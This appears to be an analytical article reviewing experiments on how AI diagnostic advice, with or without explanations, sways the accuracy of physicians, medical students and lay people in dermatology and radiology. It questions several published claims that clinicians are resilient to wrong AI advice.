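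One misleading text was about an unusual but harmless mole that the AI had called a melanoma. It said that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", and asymmetry was one of the warning signs taught in the lesson. Xu and colleagues report that the texts rarely described a sign that was absent but often cited one that was only partly present or hard to see. Someone who has just learned the rule can apply it to the photograph and seem to confirm the AI's diagnosis.

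Physicians showed the opposite pattern, gaining least with text and most with the diagnosis alone, although the difference was not significant. Wrong advice changed their accuracy by no more than about 2 points with any display. Lead author Orson Xu explains in MIT's article that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people may use the explanation to form their initial opinion.

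### How much the physicians had to lose

Before seeing any advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the photographs. Even if they had followed every piece of wrong advice, their accuracy on those photographs could have fallen by only about 11.5 percentage points. The lay people started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could have fallen much further.

When wrong advice came with a text explanation, lay people lost about 30% of the correct answers they would otherwise have given, assuming their unaided accuracy was the same on those images. The study's statistics imply that about 26 physicians saw text explanations after first judging alone. They would have made about 65 diagnoses with wrong advice, and their initial diagnosis would have been right in about seven of those cases. If the explanations had misled physicians as much as lay people, the physicians would have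 lost about two correct answers, which the experiment could easily have missed.

The two tasks also differed in whether switching to the AI's wrong answer always lowered accuracy. It did for lay people, who had only two options, so anyone who switched to the wrong one must have been right before. A physician who typed "psoriasis" for a case of Lyme disease and then switched to the AI's "pityriasis rosea," which was also wrong, followed bad advice with no loss of accuracy. To find such switches, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

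Stable accuracy does not establish that clinicians "caught AI errors", as MIT's article says they did. If the physicians were as accurate on the images the AI got wrong as on the rest, their first diagnosis of those images was wrong nearly nine times in ten, with or without the AI's advice. They may have rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis but kept a different wrong diagnosis.

The physicians also used much less of the good advice than they could have. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was correct about 33% of the time, far below the AI's own rate. At least one of their three diagnoses was correct about 60% of the time, so they often listed the AI's answer below their own. People who give all advice limited weight will resist bad advice even if they can't recognise it.

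A regression in the study's supplement does not necessarily contradict the claim of resilience. The change in physicians' accuracy was 35 points worse after wrong advice than after right advice. The supplement describes this as a drop in performance, but the difference would be the same if right advice added 35 points and wrong advice changed nothing.

Diagnosing a rash from a photograph alone is hard even for specialists, so the low starting accuracy does not mean that these physicians were unusually poor at it. Groh, Badri and Daneshjou (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, ran a similar experiment that included 389 dermatologists. Without AI, the dermatologists were right 38% of the time and primary care physicians 19%, according to The Hospitalist.

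### The comparison with medical students

To address the objection that lay people and physicians had different tasks, Xu and colleagues gave the medical students the same task as the physicians. They then compared the share of people in each group who were "deferential", meaning they answered correctly only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, this share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was 7.3 percentage points lower among people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease.

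This makes the task the same for both groups, but the measure does not separate following the AI from not knowing the answer. A physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of missing both images if the AI got two wrong, and a 69% chance of missing all three if it got three wrong. Most such physicians would therefore count as deferential. Students who knew less dermatology would miss more of these images, so they would look more deferential even if they followed the AI no more often.

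The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice. Among lay people, initial accuracy was 65.8% for the deferential group and 72.5% for the rest. Less accurate participants may well rely on the AI more, but they are also more likely to misjudge the images used to assign them to a group.

The regression does not show resilience rising steadily with experience, although Columbia DBMI's article says it "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". People with 10 to 20 years of experience were 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years. For those with more than 20 years, the difference was only 3 points and could easily be due to chance. The physician data also include an under-18 age group, so at least one participant's age or profession must be wrong.

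### Confidence and accuracy

Text explanations did appear to help physicians in one respect, by bringing their confidence closer to their accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that the correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with text. When the AI was wrong, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with text than with the other displays, but text made the match worse for lay people.

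The researchers suggest that physicians were wary of the text and therefore thought harder. That is possible, but the correlation seems to come from only about 26 people, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.74. It also appears to compare physicians with one another, so a high value would mean that the more accurate physicians were more confident. That would help in choosing whom to ask for a second opinion, but it would not mean that any one physician could tell which of their own diagnoses to doubt.

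### When the AI goes first

Participants in the AI-first order answered while viewing the photograph and the advice together, then could reconsider after the advice disappeared. Among physicians given text, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher in this order than in the human-first order, where they judged alone first. Xu and colleagues conclude that showing text too early can undermine even physicians' resistance, and recommend the human-first order.

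The evidence for this is thin. Adjusting for other differences between the groups reduced the 19-point difference to 12 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Judging from the study's statistics, fewer than 60 physicians seem to have worked in the AI-first order, or about 14 for each display, so the unadjusted difference amounts to about three people. Among physicians who saw only the diagnosis, the order made almost no difference. For lay people, the deferential share was about 8 points higher on average when the AI went first, also not a significant difference.

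Final accuracy was also nearly the same in both orders, for both lay people and physicians. Everett and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in physicians' overall scores. Asking for a judgement first may still be worthwhile because it records what the clinician thought, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it to improve diagnoses.

### Arrows on chest X-rays

Gaube and colleagues compared 106 radiologists with 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine on the same X-rays. Physicians in the second group often read chest X-rays but have had little formal training in reading them. Everyone received a written description of the findings and a diagnosis. On half of the X-rays, chosen at random, arrows also pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on.

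| | Effect of arrows on accuracy | Effect of arrows on rating of the advice (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and emergency medicine | +5.7 points (p = 0.042) | +0.24 (p = 0.011) |
| Radiology | +3.4 points (p = 0.120) | +0.11 (p = 0.195) |

The arrows clearly helped the non-radiologists, while the radiologists' smaller gain could be due to chance. The radiologists may still benefit, since the two gains differ by only about 2 points and the radiologists had little room to improve. Their accuracy was 88% even in their weakest condition. On the hardest X-ray, where both groups did much worse, the arrows seemed to help radiologists substantially too.

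All the advice was correct, and the researchers scored physicians as accurate when they agreed with it, so the 5.7-point gain means that arrows made non-radiologists agree with the advice more often. The arrows may have shown them something they had overlooked, in which case they would probably have questioned an arrow pointing at healthy lung. Or the arrows may have made the advice look better founded, in which case they would have been more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

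Gaube and colleagues suspect that their participants would have followed wrong advice, because physicians in their earlier experiment with the same X-rays often did. A superficial cue also influenced their radiologists, who were 0.32 points more confident in their diagnosis, on a seven-point scale, when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human colleague. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two labels.

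### Specialists who followed wrong advice

Two imaging experiments grouped specialists by experience and gave them wrong advice. One is the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In the other, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries. Each reader saw every scan with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as the funnel-shaped start of a small artery.

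| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, with a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Middle | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. It protected the aneurysm readers completely, but the most experienced mammogram readers still did 37 points worse when the AI was wrong. The aneurysm result is fragile because each percentage comes from 30 readings, probably by only three people.

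The difference may also come from what the specialists had to judge. A reader who knows what the start of a small artery looks like can recognize one at the marked spot and dismiss the mark. Mammogram ratings are a matter of degree, and no feature of the image determines whether a lump belongs in category 3 or category 4, so an expert has less basis for rejecting an AI rating of 4.

Other studies found that experience gave no protection. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, radiologists' average error did not differ significantly by how long they had been reading mammograms. However, that average seems to count overdiagnosis as positive and underdiagnosis as negative, so large mistakes in opposite directions would cancel out. The Milan study had only six radiologists, too few for a useful comparison by seniority.

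These experiments tested wrong advice with marks or ratings, but did not compare explained with unexplained advice at each level of experience. Spitzer and colleagues compared formats among experienced radiologists and found that years of practice did not protect them from the differential list, the more misleading format.

### Skill, difficulty and the habit of deferring

The best explanation for these mixed results is that skill at the particular task protects clinicians from misleading explanations, and a medical degree or job title is a poor guide to that skill. A primary care physician is not an expert in identifying rashes from photographs, for example, and a radiologist who specializes in brain scans may be no better than an emergency physician at choosing an insulin dose.

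Expertise can protect a person in one part of a case but not in the next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology trainees saw wrong AI estimates of the risk in breast images. When the trainees put the image in the right BI-RADS category, 19.4% of them still changed their plan for the patient to fit the AI's estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. Trainees constantly practise sorting images by a standard scheme, but they have less experience of deciding who needs a biopsy.

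Case difficulty matters for the same reason, because a specialist facing a hard enough case is closer to a novice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, an AI assistant improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. A hospital that tests its specialists on routine images may therefore overestimate how well they resist bad advice on the hard cases where they most want help.

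But unaided accuracy can't be the whole explanation. In the aneurysm study, the most and least experienced readers rated exactly the same share of scans as unremarkable when working alone. Only the least experienced changed their minds when the AI marked something. Perhaps the experts had already seen and identified the harmless feature, while the novices hadn't noticed it and couldn't identify it when the AI pointed it out.

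Some people may also be more inclined to defer to AI. Xu and colleagues gave physicians and students three short puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In one, mould on a loaf of bread doubles in size every day and covers the loaf after 40 days. It covered half the loaf on day 39, not day 20. For each additional puzzle a person solved, their chance of being deferential was 4.4 points lower, after adjustment for medical role and knowledge of skin disease. People who check their first thought may also check the AI's advice, although better puzzle-solvers may just be better diagnosticians.

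People with similar jobs react differently to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with AI advice alone to 82.7%, but only 34 improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The sonographers in Nicolson and colleagues' study also reacted in opposite ways, and their experience did not predict who would benefit.

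Such differences may reflect chance rather than a stable habit of deferring, because someone who judges a small set of images twice will often score a little higher or lower the second time. To tell which, researchers would need to retest the same clinicians on new cases and see whether the same people followed the AI's errors.

What hospitals should do depends partly on why clinicians defer to AI. Xu and colleagues want systems to adapt to each user, for example by asking highly deferential people how confident they are before they finalise a diagnosis. That could work if deference is mostly a habit. But if it comes mainly from not knowing the answer, the same radiologist may need no prompt for a broken rib and a second opinion for a rare lung disease. A system that labels people as deferential or resilient would then get many cases wrong.
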